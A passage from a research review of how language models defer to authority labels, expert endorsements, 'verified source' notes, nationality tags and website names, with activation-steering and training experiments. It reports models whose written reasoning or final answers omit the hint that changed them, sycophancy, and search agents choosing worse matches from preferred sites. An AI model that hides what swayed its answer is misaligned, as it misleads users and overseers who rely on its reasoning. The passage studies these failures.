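| Other language models | 16.0% | 15.5% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models, differing by no more than 2 points. These percentages overstate every group's influence, because they count a model as following the group even if it would have been wrong anyway. On the reading questions, the models were wrong 10% to 12% of the time in the blind condition, so nine other models added about 5 points to the error rate, while nine experts added about 25.

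Bajaj and Tiganj then had one person and one language model disagree. The tested models changed their blind answer on only 7% to 13% of questions when the person was an expert and 4% to 10% when the person was a friend. Of these changes, 81% to 95% were towards the expert, depending on the area, but only 28% to 40% were towards the friend, so the tested models do not simply favour humans over AI.

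Because the groups were right only half the time, Bajaj and Tiganj attribute the experts' influence to the label rather than to real reliability. But the models saw each question separately, so they could not learn how often the experts were right. The prompts also did not identify the other language model, which could have been a weak one. The experiment shows that models give experts more weight, but not that they give them too much.

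### Does the written reasoning mention the expert?

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that an endorsement misled it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers, using six types of hint, including an appeal to a professor's authority. Across all six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extended the test to 12 models with public weights.

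In Young's version, a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject endorsed a wrong answer. This led the model to switch to that answer in 2,034 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the model's reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence in 53.9% of them. The figure was 97.3% under a different method, which counted any reasoning that matched phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

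The gap arises because a model can mention the professor's opinion, then argue for the same answer as if it had reached it independently. The phrase search counts this as disclosure, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not. The definition of disclosure therefore matters as much as the model being tested. The definition may also partly explain why Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 across all hints was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's, though Young's hints were also more explicit.

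Many users see only the final answer. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords. When the professor had swayed the model, both mentioned the professor or expertise in 58.8% of cases, only the reasoning did in 38.7%, and neither did in 2.4%. A user who read only the final answer would have seen no sign of the professor about 41% of the time. Models differed widely. For example, across all types of hint, none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 affected answers mentioned the hint, although its reasoning did in 93% of cases.

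A model's reasoning can also hide an expert's influence behind a false argument. In one example from Joswin and colleagues, a newborn's nappies smell of caramel, a classic sign of maple syrup urine disease. Qwen3-8B identified the disease correctly in the blind condition. When a physician endorsed an answer that fits a different disorder, phenylketonuria, the model attributed the smell to that disorder in its reasoning. A reader without medical knowledge would have had no obvious reason to doubt the confident diagnosis. Joswin and colleagues selected such examples to illustrate types of failure, so the examples do not show how common the problem is.

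*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which also uses a Stanford professor's endorsement as a hint, argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, the professor's suggestion might prompt the model to consider an argument that then determines its answer. The omission still matters to a user who wants to know whether the model would have reached the same answer without the hint.

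Developers of training methods now use acknowledgement of hints to measure success. *CRoS* (2026), which aims to make written reasoning more faithful, reports the share of matched flips in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. This score does not measure how often a model is misled. A model that flips on 10 questions out of 1,000 and acknowledges the hint in 8 of them scores 80%, the same as a model that flips on 500 and acknowledges it in 400.

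## Notes that call a wrong answer verified

A note in a prompt can attribute an answer to "the verified source" without identifying the source or who verified it. Kumar and Chopra, in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that in seven of eight models, one such note overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers to trivia questions. They also looked inside some of the models and found evidence that deference to a source is partly separate from sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

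### Three versions of each question

Each question came with two possible answers, one right and one plausible but wrong, and the model had to reply in a short sentence. Kumar and Chopra prepared three versions of each question. The first had no note, the second had a note attributing the right answer to the verified source, and the third had a note attributing the wrong answer to that source.

Kumar and Chopra counted matched flips, cases where a note changes a model's correct answer to a wrong one. For example, Qwen3.5 correctly answered that a furlong contains ten chains, but switched to eight when the note gave that number. The flip rate covers only questions the model got right without a note, so it excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

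| Model | Wrong without a note (%) | Matched flips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9 | 65.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2 | 82.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2 | 82.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 44.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4 | 87.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1 | 0.6 |

Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. Without a note, OLMo-3.1 did slightly worse than chance. But guessing can't explain the result for GPT-5.4. If all its mistakes came from guessing between two options at random, only about 9% of its correct answers were lucky, but the note overturned 45% of its correct answers.

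Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception. Its figures exclude the 23% of replies that the scoring program could not interpret, but its result is still far from the others. It may not resist every cue of this kind, since Dessai found that authority marks in images sometimes led it to answer wrongly.

### From a hedged suggestion to a verified source

Any note that names a wrong answer might sway a model, as the dog's suggestions did in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. To test whether the wording itself matters, Kumar and Chopra gave the five models with public weights the same question and wrong answer, and changed only the wording of the note. The weakest note began "One source suggests the answer might be", a stronger one "It is strongly suggested", and the strongest "According to the verified source".

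In all five models, the hedged note caused the fewest flips and the verified note the most, although the wordings in between did not always fall in order. The presence of a note alone therefore can't explain the effect. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer 10% of the time without a note, about 13% with the hedged note, 21% with the assertive note, and 66% to 67% with two notes that mentioned a verified source.

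The notes differ in confidence as well as authority, since some say "might be" and others say "is". But for Gemma-4, the big jump came between a confident note without a source and the notes with a verified one, so the source seems to have mattered more than the confidence. Testing a note that began "According to a source" would have shown how much the word "verified" adds.

### A verified source and a self-declared expert

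Kumar and Chopra also compared the note with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The note raised GPT-OSS's rate of wrong answers by 79 percentage points, and the user raised it by 21. For Grok-4.20, the increases were 80 points and less than 1 point. GPT-5.4's rate rose 35 points with the note and fell 3 points with the user. But the user had 85% as much effect as the note on Qwen3.5, and the two had about the same effect on OLMo-2.

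"Pretty sure" is weaker than a flat statement, and the two cues also appeared in different places. In a later test on three models, the researchers quoted the same claim after either "The speaker is a verified expert source" or "The speaker is the user". With this matched wording, the gap between source and user fell from 87 points to 50 for GPT-OSS and from 35 to 20 for Qwen3.5. Wording evidently matters, but the matched test is also flawed, because the user no longer claimed any expertise.

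Newer models also favour sources over users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on exam questions. A wrong answer swayed the models far more often when it was attributed to a credible source, such as a textbook or a professor, than when it was attributed to the user. When the user and the source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's.

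Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how often the models adopted the user's mistake. The researchers argue that this kind of sycophancy comes mainly from failing to weigh information properly, and less from trying to please the user. If so, agreeing with a user and deferring to a source might depend on the same processes inside the model.

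### Finding a direction and removing it

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list in each layer. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find an activation direction, researchers average the activations for each of two kinds of prompt and subtract one average from the other. The result is the average shift in activations from one kind of prompt to the other.

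Kumar and Chopra calculated a source direction by subtracting the average without a note from the average with a wrong note. They calculated a user direction in the same way from prompts in which the user claimed expertise. They then removed each direction from the model's activations as it answered, using this formula:

*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and α sets how much to remove. The product *h* · *v* measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (2, 1), and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). Then *h* · *v* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. With α at 1, the formula subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which no longer extends along the direction.

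If a single process handled both cues, removing either direction should weaken both kinds of compliance about equally. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 in percentage points.

| Direction removed | Change in following the source | Change in following the user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant (control) | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The control direction separates the model's ordinary assistant behaviour from its behaviour when playing other characters. Removing it had almost no effect, so disturbing the assistant role does not explain the other effects.

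Before any direction was removed, Qwen3.5 followed the source about 87% of the time and the user about 59%. Removing the source direction therefore cut its compliance with the source by about four-fifths, but its compliance with the user by less than a third. Removing the user direction cut compliance with the source by about an eighth and with the user by 70%.

The pattern was similar in GPT-OSS but less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37 points and removing the user direction reduced it by 34. In OLMo-2, removing the control direction reduced compliance with the source as much as removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra left that model out of their conclusion.

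The separation is surprising because the two directions are so alike. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart, but the source and user directions were about 24 degrees apart in Qwen3.5 and 6 degrees apart in GPT-OSS. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent that someone has endorsed an answer, and that the small difference between them reflects who endorsed it. They did not test this explanation directly.

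### Changing who appears to be speaking

Removing a direction also removes whatever the source and user cues have in common. Kumar and Chopra therefore built a second test, the attribution patch, around the difference between the cues. They measured the average shift in activations that each cue caused, compared with prompts with neither cue. They then subtracted the user's shift from the source's and removed the part that lay along the average of the two shifts. The remaining pattern distinguishes a source's claim from a user's.

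The researchers then added or subtracted this activation pattern while the model read the cue, without changing the text. Pushing the activations towards the user should make a model comply less with a cue from a source, and pushing them towards the source should make it comply more with a cue from a user.

Both effects appeared in all three models tested. In GPT-OSS, the first change reduced compliance with the source by 30.5 points, and the second raised compliance with the user by 32.0 points. The first change closed 61% of the original gap between source and user in GPT-OSS, 57% in OLMo-3.1 and 55% in Qwen3.5. The effects also appeared with three wordings and when the cue came before the question.

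This is stronger evidence than the removal test, because Kumar and Chopra fixed the settings before trying them on 512 new questions. In the removal test, they had chosen layers where the effect was large. But the pattern may partly represent the difference between a verified expert and an ordinary person, because the cues differed in that way too.

The two kinds of deference still overlap. Shapira and colleagues found the 1,000 weights that most supported sycophancy in each of two smaller models and set them to zero. This made the models less sycophantic, but also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend on some, but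 not all, of the same weights.

### Removal as a remedy

Removing a direction might also protect a model from misleading notes. Kumar and Chopra tested this on trivia and on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. They removed an authority direction, which averages the shifts caused by notes endorsing right and wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of wrong notes that each model followed before and after the removal.

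| Model | Trivia | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7 → 5.2 | 57.3 → 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9 → 44.0 | 87.6 → 73.0 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4 → 64.0 | 96.2 → 78.0 |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8 → 53.3 | 89.0 → 66.5 |
| Gemma-4 | 58.7 → 55.8 | 97.7 → 97.1 |

Only Qwen3.5 became resistant to wrong notes. The next three models improved but still followed them at least 44% of the time. Some of their apparent recoveries would not have helped a reader. For example, OLMo-3.1 answered that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added the correct year, 1961, after an answer marker. The scoring program counted this as correct.

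The method failed in Gemma-4, even though the model's authority direction tracked the presence and strength of an endorsement. A pattern can accompany a behaviour without controlling it. Joswin and colleagues similarly found that a direction averaged across questions had little effect on deference to physicians, and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failure to find a direction for giving in to pushback.

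Kumar and Chopra detected no loss of general ability, but they used only 300 questions from one standard test and 200 maths problems from another. Qwen3.5's score on the maths problems fell by 4 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 13.6 to a gain of 5.7. Across the models, the results are compatible with losses of roughly 6 to 14 points.

The most important missing test is whether the models could still learn from a correct note. Every note in the remedy test endorsed the wrong one of two answers, so a model that always rejected the note would have scored perfectly. Qwen3.5's 5.2% needs checking for this reason. It got 25% of the questions in the main test wrong without any note, so 5.2% is suspiciously low unless the remedy test used only questions it could already answer. Kumar and Chopra mention such a restriction for PIQA but not for trivia.

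Some models that resist bad suggestions also resist good ones. Shapira and colleagues ran a test in which half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A test limited to wrong suggestions would make Opus 5 look better and would not measure how many corrections it turns down.

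### Does the prompt invite trust?

Whoever wrote the prompt arguably invited the models to accept the note vouching for an answer, by giving no reason to doubt it and asking for one short sentence. A person given the same question might well assume that the answer had been supplied. But the note did not identify its source, and GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time without it, so the source would have to be very reliable to justify overruling the model.

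Instructions can change how much a model trusts the material it is given. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models questions about news events along with a passage containing a false answer. They kept the passage fixed and changed the instructions. In one version, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed. In another, they told it to check the passage's reliability but to treat the passage as the primary basis for its answer.

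For events that the models could have learned about in training, the second version raised o4-mini's rate of false answers from 34% to 87% and GPT-5.1's from 43% to 75%. A third version warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. Across the five models tested, it restored 83% to 99% of the correct answers lost under the second version. When the passages were true, accuracy differed by less than a point from the first version, so the models had not simply stopped using the passages.

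The prompts in *Authority Bias in Language Models* did not tell the model how to treat the note, so the flip rates partly reflect what each model does by default. A warning might lower them considerably. But the lack of instructions doesn't fully explain the effect. Even when Lai and Huang told the models to give the answer they believed, the five models adopted between 34% and 82% of the false answers. In GradeTrap, an official answer key changed models' choices despite an explicit instruction to ignore it.

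A warning helps less when the model has no prior knowledge of the subject. For events too recent to be in o4-mini's training data, the warning reduced false answers only from 82% to 75%, and accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

If models treated verification as evidence, they should also be more careful with information marked as unverified. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this with Claude Opus 5, which had to find an invented item's colour code. It adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials with a plain record and in 15 of 24 when the record included an "unchecked" label. The labelled record also had nine other added fields, and the number of trials was small. When the plain version was repeated four days later, the model adopted the wrong code in 7 of 24 trials.

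In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool for checking the code. The model used it in all 144 trials and answered correctly every time. Checking is a better safeguard than general distrust because the model can still use information that is correct.

### When a user and a database disagree

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt. Li, Guo and colleagues studied what happens when the retrieved text contradicts the user in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (2025). They use the term "authority bias" for a tendency to side with the user, whom they treat as the authority.

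Researchers took Wikipedia passages that answered a question, made a copy of each with a false answer, and had a language model reword one of the two versions. They then put both versions in a prompt, labelling one as from a database and the other as from the user. They tested six models, all now old. ChatGPT-3.5 answered wrongly 5.4% of the time when the false passage was labelled as the database's and 11.6% when it was labelled as the user's. For Mistral, the figures were 2.5% and 19.8%.

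All six models made more mistakes when the user's passage was the false one than when the database's was, whichever came first. Order made a large difference for one model, Vicuna, whose gap was 23 points when the database's passage came first and 1.5 points when the user's did. Li, Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that order is not a significant factor.

The prompt in this experiment may also have encouraged the result. The user's message asked the model to read the user's paragraphs and answer a question, which is close to an instruction to rely on them. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the user had special expertise, so the model's preference for those paragraphs may have little to do with authority.

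Later models, by contrast, are mostly influenced more by documents than by users. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models on two sets of questions, attributing short claims to either a user or a document. Documents had more influence in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Llama models relied more on users before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and more on documents afterwards. Different prompts may also help explain why the two studies' results differ.

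Li, Chu and colleagues measured both sides of the problem that the remedy test in *Authority Bias in Language Models* left open. On average, the models kept a correct answer when given a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the source, but accepted a correct claim that fixed their mistake 78% to 90% of the time. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting claims raised the rate at which it kept correct answers from 18% to 67%, but lowered the rate at which it accepted corrections from 92% to 65%.

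Li, Guo and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by giving the model more evidence. Their system finds sentences that contradict each other, searches the web for the disputed facts and tells the model which passage is more reliable. On the hardest questions, it reduced Llama 3 8B's gap between errors caused by users and errors caused by the database from 15.4 points to 5.3. The system took about 4.3 seconds per question, roughly ten times as long as asking the model to reason about the conflict by itself.

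## The same text under a different author, outlet or shop

Most of the experiments so far asked models which claim or answer was correct. People also use models to assess opinions, pick out good articles and choose products, and changing the name attached to the same text can change those decisions. In the experiments below, models agreed less with some statements when told that a Chinese person had written them, and search agents often passed over a better match if it came from a website they tended to avoid. These results don't directly measure judgements of truth, because a model can agree with a policy, rate an article highly or prefer a shop without deciding whether any claim is true.

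### Statements attributed to people from China

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested four models from late 2024 or early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccination mandates, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800.

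Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) and briefly explained the rating. It did this ten times per statement, once in the blind condition and once for each of nine authors. The author was an unspecified person, a person from China, France or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models along with its home country. This gave 192,000 ratings.

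In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writing model and rating model. The researchers had asked the models for the right position to hold on each topic, and the models mostly wrote moderate statements that the others could accept. With agreement this high, naming an author could lower it far more than raise it.

Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most on statements about Taiwan's sovereignty, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza. The table shows the change from the blind condition on these topics.

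| Model | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

Mistral's change was not significant, although o3-mini's smaller change was. A few very low ratings from Mistral could explain this, because the main statistical test compares the ranks of the ratings rather than their averages.

Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2 points, and the three international topics account for about half of that. Agreement fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine but rose by 1.2 on Gaza. Since each topic had the same number of statements, the drop on Taiwan must have been about 51 points. The University of Zurich's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, gives a drop of "up to 75 percent" for DeepSeek on topics such as Taiwan, which may refer to the statements written by one of the models.

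The models' explanations suggest that agreement dropped because the statements did not fit the author's stated nationality. DeepSeek gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the author was "a person", and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the second rating was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author became "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system.

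Germani and Spitale therefore attribute the effect to the models' expectations about what people from a country believe, rather than to hostility towards Chinese people. On this view, a model asked to rate its own agreement with a statement partly rates how well the statement fits its supposed author. This would explain why the Chinese label had no visible effect on environmental topics, and why the American label lowered agreement on healthcare more than the Chinese label did.

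Another possibility is that developers trained the models to be careful around official positions. When the researchers told DeepSeek that it had written a statement supporting Taiwan's independence, it gave 0% agreement, and its reasoning weighed the Chinese government's position against the quality of the argument. But the label also described DeepSeek as a model from China, so expectations about the author could have produced the same result.

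### Why nationality is a clearer distractor

Unlike the name of a water agency or a civil registry, the label "a person from China" is almost no evidence of how much the author knows about Taiwan, Ukraine or media freedom. Nationality might matter for a claim based on first-hand experience, such as what a visit to a Chinese hospital is like, but the statements in this experiment were general arguments that anyone could make.

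The pattern of the changes is also hard to defend as a judgement of reliability. If a model had reason to think Chinese authors were less reliable, it should have trusted them less on Gaza too. Contradicting their own government's position hardly makes a person less credible, and readers often take such a statement more seriously because the author isn't just repeating the official line.

However, many of the statements are about what governments should do, so they have no correct rating. The experiment shows that the ratings were inconsistent, not that they became less accurate. Attaching the same nationalities to factual claims with known answers would show whether the label also affects judgements of truth.

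### Statements attributed to AI

Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model had a much smaller effect. Compared with the blind condition, agreement fell by 0.85 points in Mistral, 0.53 in DeepSeek and 0.34 in Grok 2, and rose by 0.6 in o3-mini. In the press release, Spitale calls this "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", a strong description of changes smaller than one point. With thousands of ratings in each condition, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

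Three of the models also agreed slightly less when told the author was "a person", so part of the change seems to come from naming any author. For o3-mini, the human label raised agreement by 0.67 points, almost exactly as much as the AI label did. Language models had written every statement, so the AI label was accurate.

Naming a particular model sometimes mattered more. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's average agreement was 98.3% when it was told that it had written the statements, and 94.8% when it was told that Grok 2 or o3-mini had. DeepSeek, by contrast, tended to agree less with statements about international politics when they were attributed to DeepSeek itself. The labels also gave the named model's home country, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model's name from the effect of the country.

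The University of Zurich advises people who use AI to evaluate text to ask each question twice, with and without the source. This shows whether the source changed the rating, though not which rating is better. The university also suggests checking the result with another model, but that is a weaker safeguard because all four models in the experiment shifted their ratings in the same direction when the text was attributed to a Chinese author.

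### Choosing between news stories, papers and products

A named publication or shop has a reputation, unlike an anonymous person from a particular country. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tests how such names affect the choices of twelve models from six developers. For news, the researchers used ChatGPT to write 25 pairs of stories, each pair covering the same events. For research, they had ChatGPT reword the title and abstract of a real paper twice, so the tested model chose between two versions of the same work. For shopping, the options had identical product names, prices and descriptions.

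They then attached a different source to each item and asked the model to pick the story with better journalistic standards, the paper better suited to a university seminar, or the more suitable product. None of these choices required the model to judge whether the content was true. A model may choose a paper from a famous journal for a reading list and still rate its conclusions as doubtful.

The preferences depended on the subject, so the models were not simply favouring famous names. They chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer BestBuy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries, where a model with no preference would choose it 50% of the time.

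This makes the preferences more sensible, because a medical journal's editors and reviewers are better at judging medical research than computer vision. Some results were still strange. For computational linguistics papers, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist conference on machine translation. The model could also read the same abstract under either name, so it's unclear how much the journal should have affected its judgement.

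Models don't always connect an organisation with its social media account. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when the source was given by name, but 53% when it was given by its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% when it was given by the address of its X page. The model lost almost all of its preference for the service in these two cases, although it did recognise the service's website address. The researchers warn that someone could exploit this weakness by inventing a handle that resembles a trusted name. A model judging a screenshot of a post may have only the handle to identify the source.

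The larger models generally had stronger preferences. The smallest Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, chose all the shops equally often. This doesn't necessarily mean they judged the products fairly. A model that always picked the first product would get the same result, because the researchers balanced the order.

Training after the initial stage also matters. Two of the models started from the same Llama 3.1 base. The percentages for US news outlets had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 19 points in the version Meta trained to follow instructions, compared with 4 points in the version DeepSeek trained on its R1 model's reasoning.

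### Swapping the outlets on real news

The researchers repeated the test with real articles from AllSides, a US website that collects coverage of the same event from outlets on the political left, centre and right. For each of 3,855 events, a model read one article from each group and chose the one with the best journalistic standards. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version, showed them in another, and swapped them between two of the groups in three others.

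Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they chose. They chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The models already chose right-leaning articles less often when the names were hidden, so the names increased an existing difference.

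This result matters for studies of political bias in AI, because a model that repeatedly picks left-leaning articles could seem to agree with their politics when it may partly be responding to the outlets' reputations. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern that citations in AI search engines could give a few outlets too much influence over what people read.

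The researchers also told the models not to be swayed by "preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to focus on the article's quality, including its evidence and whether it gave a rounded view. This made little difference, and some models favoured left-leaning and centrist articles even more.

A more specific instruction worked better in a separate test with Amazon sellers. When told to choose on price, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When told to choose on delivery speed, it picked the fastest 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. Comparing prices is easier than ignoring an outlet's reputation, which requires the model to work out how much the reputation has affected its judgement. Most of the sellers were also little known, so the model had fewer preferences to overcome.

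The source of the models' preferences for news outlets is unclear. The researchers searched ten large collections of training text and counted how often each outlet's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. But the counts don't distinguish praise of an outlet's standards from criticism, so the models could still have learned their preferences from what people wrote about the outlets.

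### Search agents and the sites they prefer

In a real search, each site offers its own items, so a model may prefer a site because its items are better. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tried to allow for this in tests of 12 search agents, which are models that run searches and act on the results. For each of 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers, the agent searched the web, received up to ten results and selected those that met the request. It saw each result's title, web address and a short extract, but could not open the page.

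The researchers used another model to judge which of the user's requirements each result met, without showing it the source. They compared results from different sites that met the same requirements. To remove the effect of position, they reran each list with the results rotated, so that each appeared once in every position.

A simple average of these comparisons would flatter a site whose competitors were mostly unpopular. Song and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that gives each site a rating, β, and takes account of the sites it was compared with. They converted the rating into a preference score:

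preference score = (*e*^β − 1) / (*e*^β + 1 + ν*e*^(β/2))

The average site has a β of 0, and ν reflects how often the agent selects both of two results or neither. If *e*^β is 2 for some site and ν is 5, the score is 1 / (3 + 7.07), or about 0.10. This means that the agent selects the site's results 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable ones from an average site.

Every agent preferred some sites and avoided others in all three areas. For the four most common sites in each area, 110 of the 144 agent-site pairs showed a significant preference for or against the site. The median score was +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. The agents also largely agreed with each other. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another large US retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided its competitor Expedia.

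### When the worse match wins

A preference between equally good results may do a user little harm, so the researchers also compared pairs in which one result met exactly one more requirement than the other. For example, a user might want waterproof black boots for under $80, and one result meets all three requirements while the other is the wrong colour. The researchers counted how often the agent chose the worse match when it selected only one of the two.

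| Source of the worse match | Source of the better match | Worse match selected |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

These figures are medians across the agents and areas. The agents chose the worse match about two-thirds of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better match did not. Avoided sources seemed to affect choices more than preferred ones. In every area, most agents made more of these errors when choosing between a neutral site and an avoided site with the better match than when choosing between a preferred site and a neutral site with the better match.

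Some of the apparent errors are probably mistakes by the judging model, which disagreed with human annotators on 11% to 15% of the requirements. The preferred results may also have been better in ways the list of requirements missed, such as a clearer description. The researchers also classified the sites using selections from the same runs, so whatever made a site's results attractive would affect both its classification and these percentages. We therefore can't use the 68% to measure how much the site's name influenced the agents.

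### Hiding and relabelling the source

To measure the influence of site names, Song and colleagues gave the agents the same lists of results with the web addresses removed and the names masked in the text. Restoring this information raised the average score of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. Hiding the source weakened the preferences but did not remove them, so other features of the results must also have contributed.

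Restoring the web address alone produced over 80% of the change in nine of the 11 agents compared, and restoring the names in the text added little. Deleting a site's name from an article would therefore not make a test blind if the link was still visible.

In another test, the agents chose between two results that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. The researchers kept the titles and text fixed, swapped the web addresses and showed each version in both orders. This resembles the shuffling of channel names in the experiment with Chinese health videos, except that the agent was already known to prefer or avoid these sites.

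The table shows how much more often six of the agents chose a result when it carried the preferred site's address, in percentage points.

| Agent | Products | Hotels | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.8 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
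| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

The difference for Llama 4 Maverick means it chose the product with the preferred address about 82% of the time and the one with the avoided address about 18%. All 12 agents favoured the preferred address in all three areas, and 33 of the 36 differences were statistically significant. This is the study's clearest evidence that the source itself affects what agents choose.

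All but one of the agents showed the largest effect for products. A shop is arguably part of what the customer is buying, since it determines the delivery, the returns policy and the risk of a counterfeit. An agent could reasonably prefer a well-known shop when two descriptions are equally good. It's harder to justify choosing that shop's item when it fails one of the user's stated requirements. We can't infer from either choice whether the agent believes the product description.

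### Training on a misleading pattern

Song and colleagues propose that agents may learn these preferences as a shortcut. If the better product in the training examples usually comes from one shop, an agent can do well by favouring that shop without checking every requirement.

They tested this by training three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of products. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make it more likely to give the better one. The correct choice was always the product that met more of the requirements. The products came from invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, so the models had no existing bias for or against any shop.

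In one version of the training, a particular shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs. When the models were then tested on pairs of equally suitable products, they chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time. They chose it 25% to 29% of the time if it had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, and close to 50% of the time if the training pairs were evenly split. In both uneven versions, relying on the shop's name gave the right answer for 80% of the training pairs, but it was no help in the test because neither product was better.

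The same method can weaken an existing preference. Before the training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally suitable. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time. When that share was 20%, they chose Amazon 18% to 25% of the time, so correcting too far creates a preference against Amazon.

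These results show that uneven examples can create a preference, but not that the 12 agents acquired theirs this way. That explanation fits the main experiment, where sites whose results met more requirements tended to have higher preference scores. Balancing the examples is much easier with two shops than with the thousands of sites an agent might find.

### Filling in a missing price

An agent may rely on its assumptions about a source when information is missing. Search result extracts often leave out the price, even when the user has set a price limit. Some agents justified choosing a preferred shop by reasoning that its prices were usually low.

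The researchers tested this on five of the agents by adding the same suitable price to both products. In two other tests, they added no price but told the agents either that the web address had no relation to the product's price or that the less preferred shop was usually cheap. The table shows the percentage of choices in which each agent picked the preferred shop, with no intervention and with each of the three.

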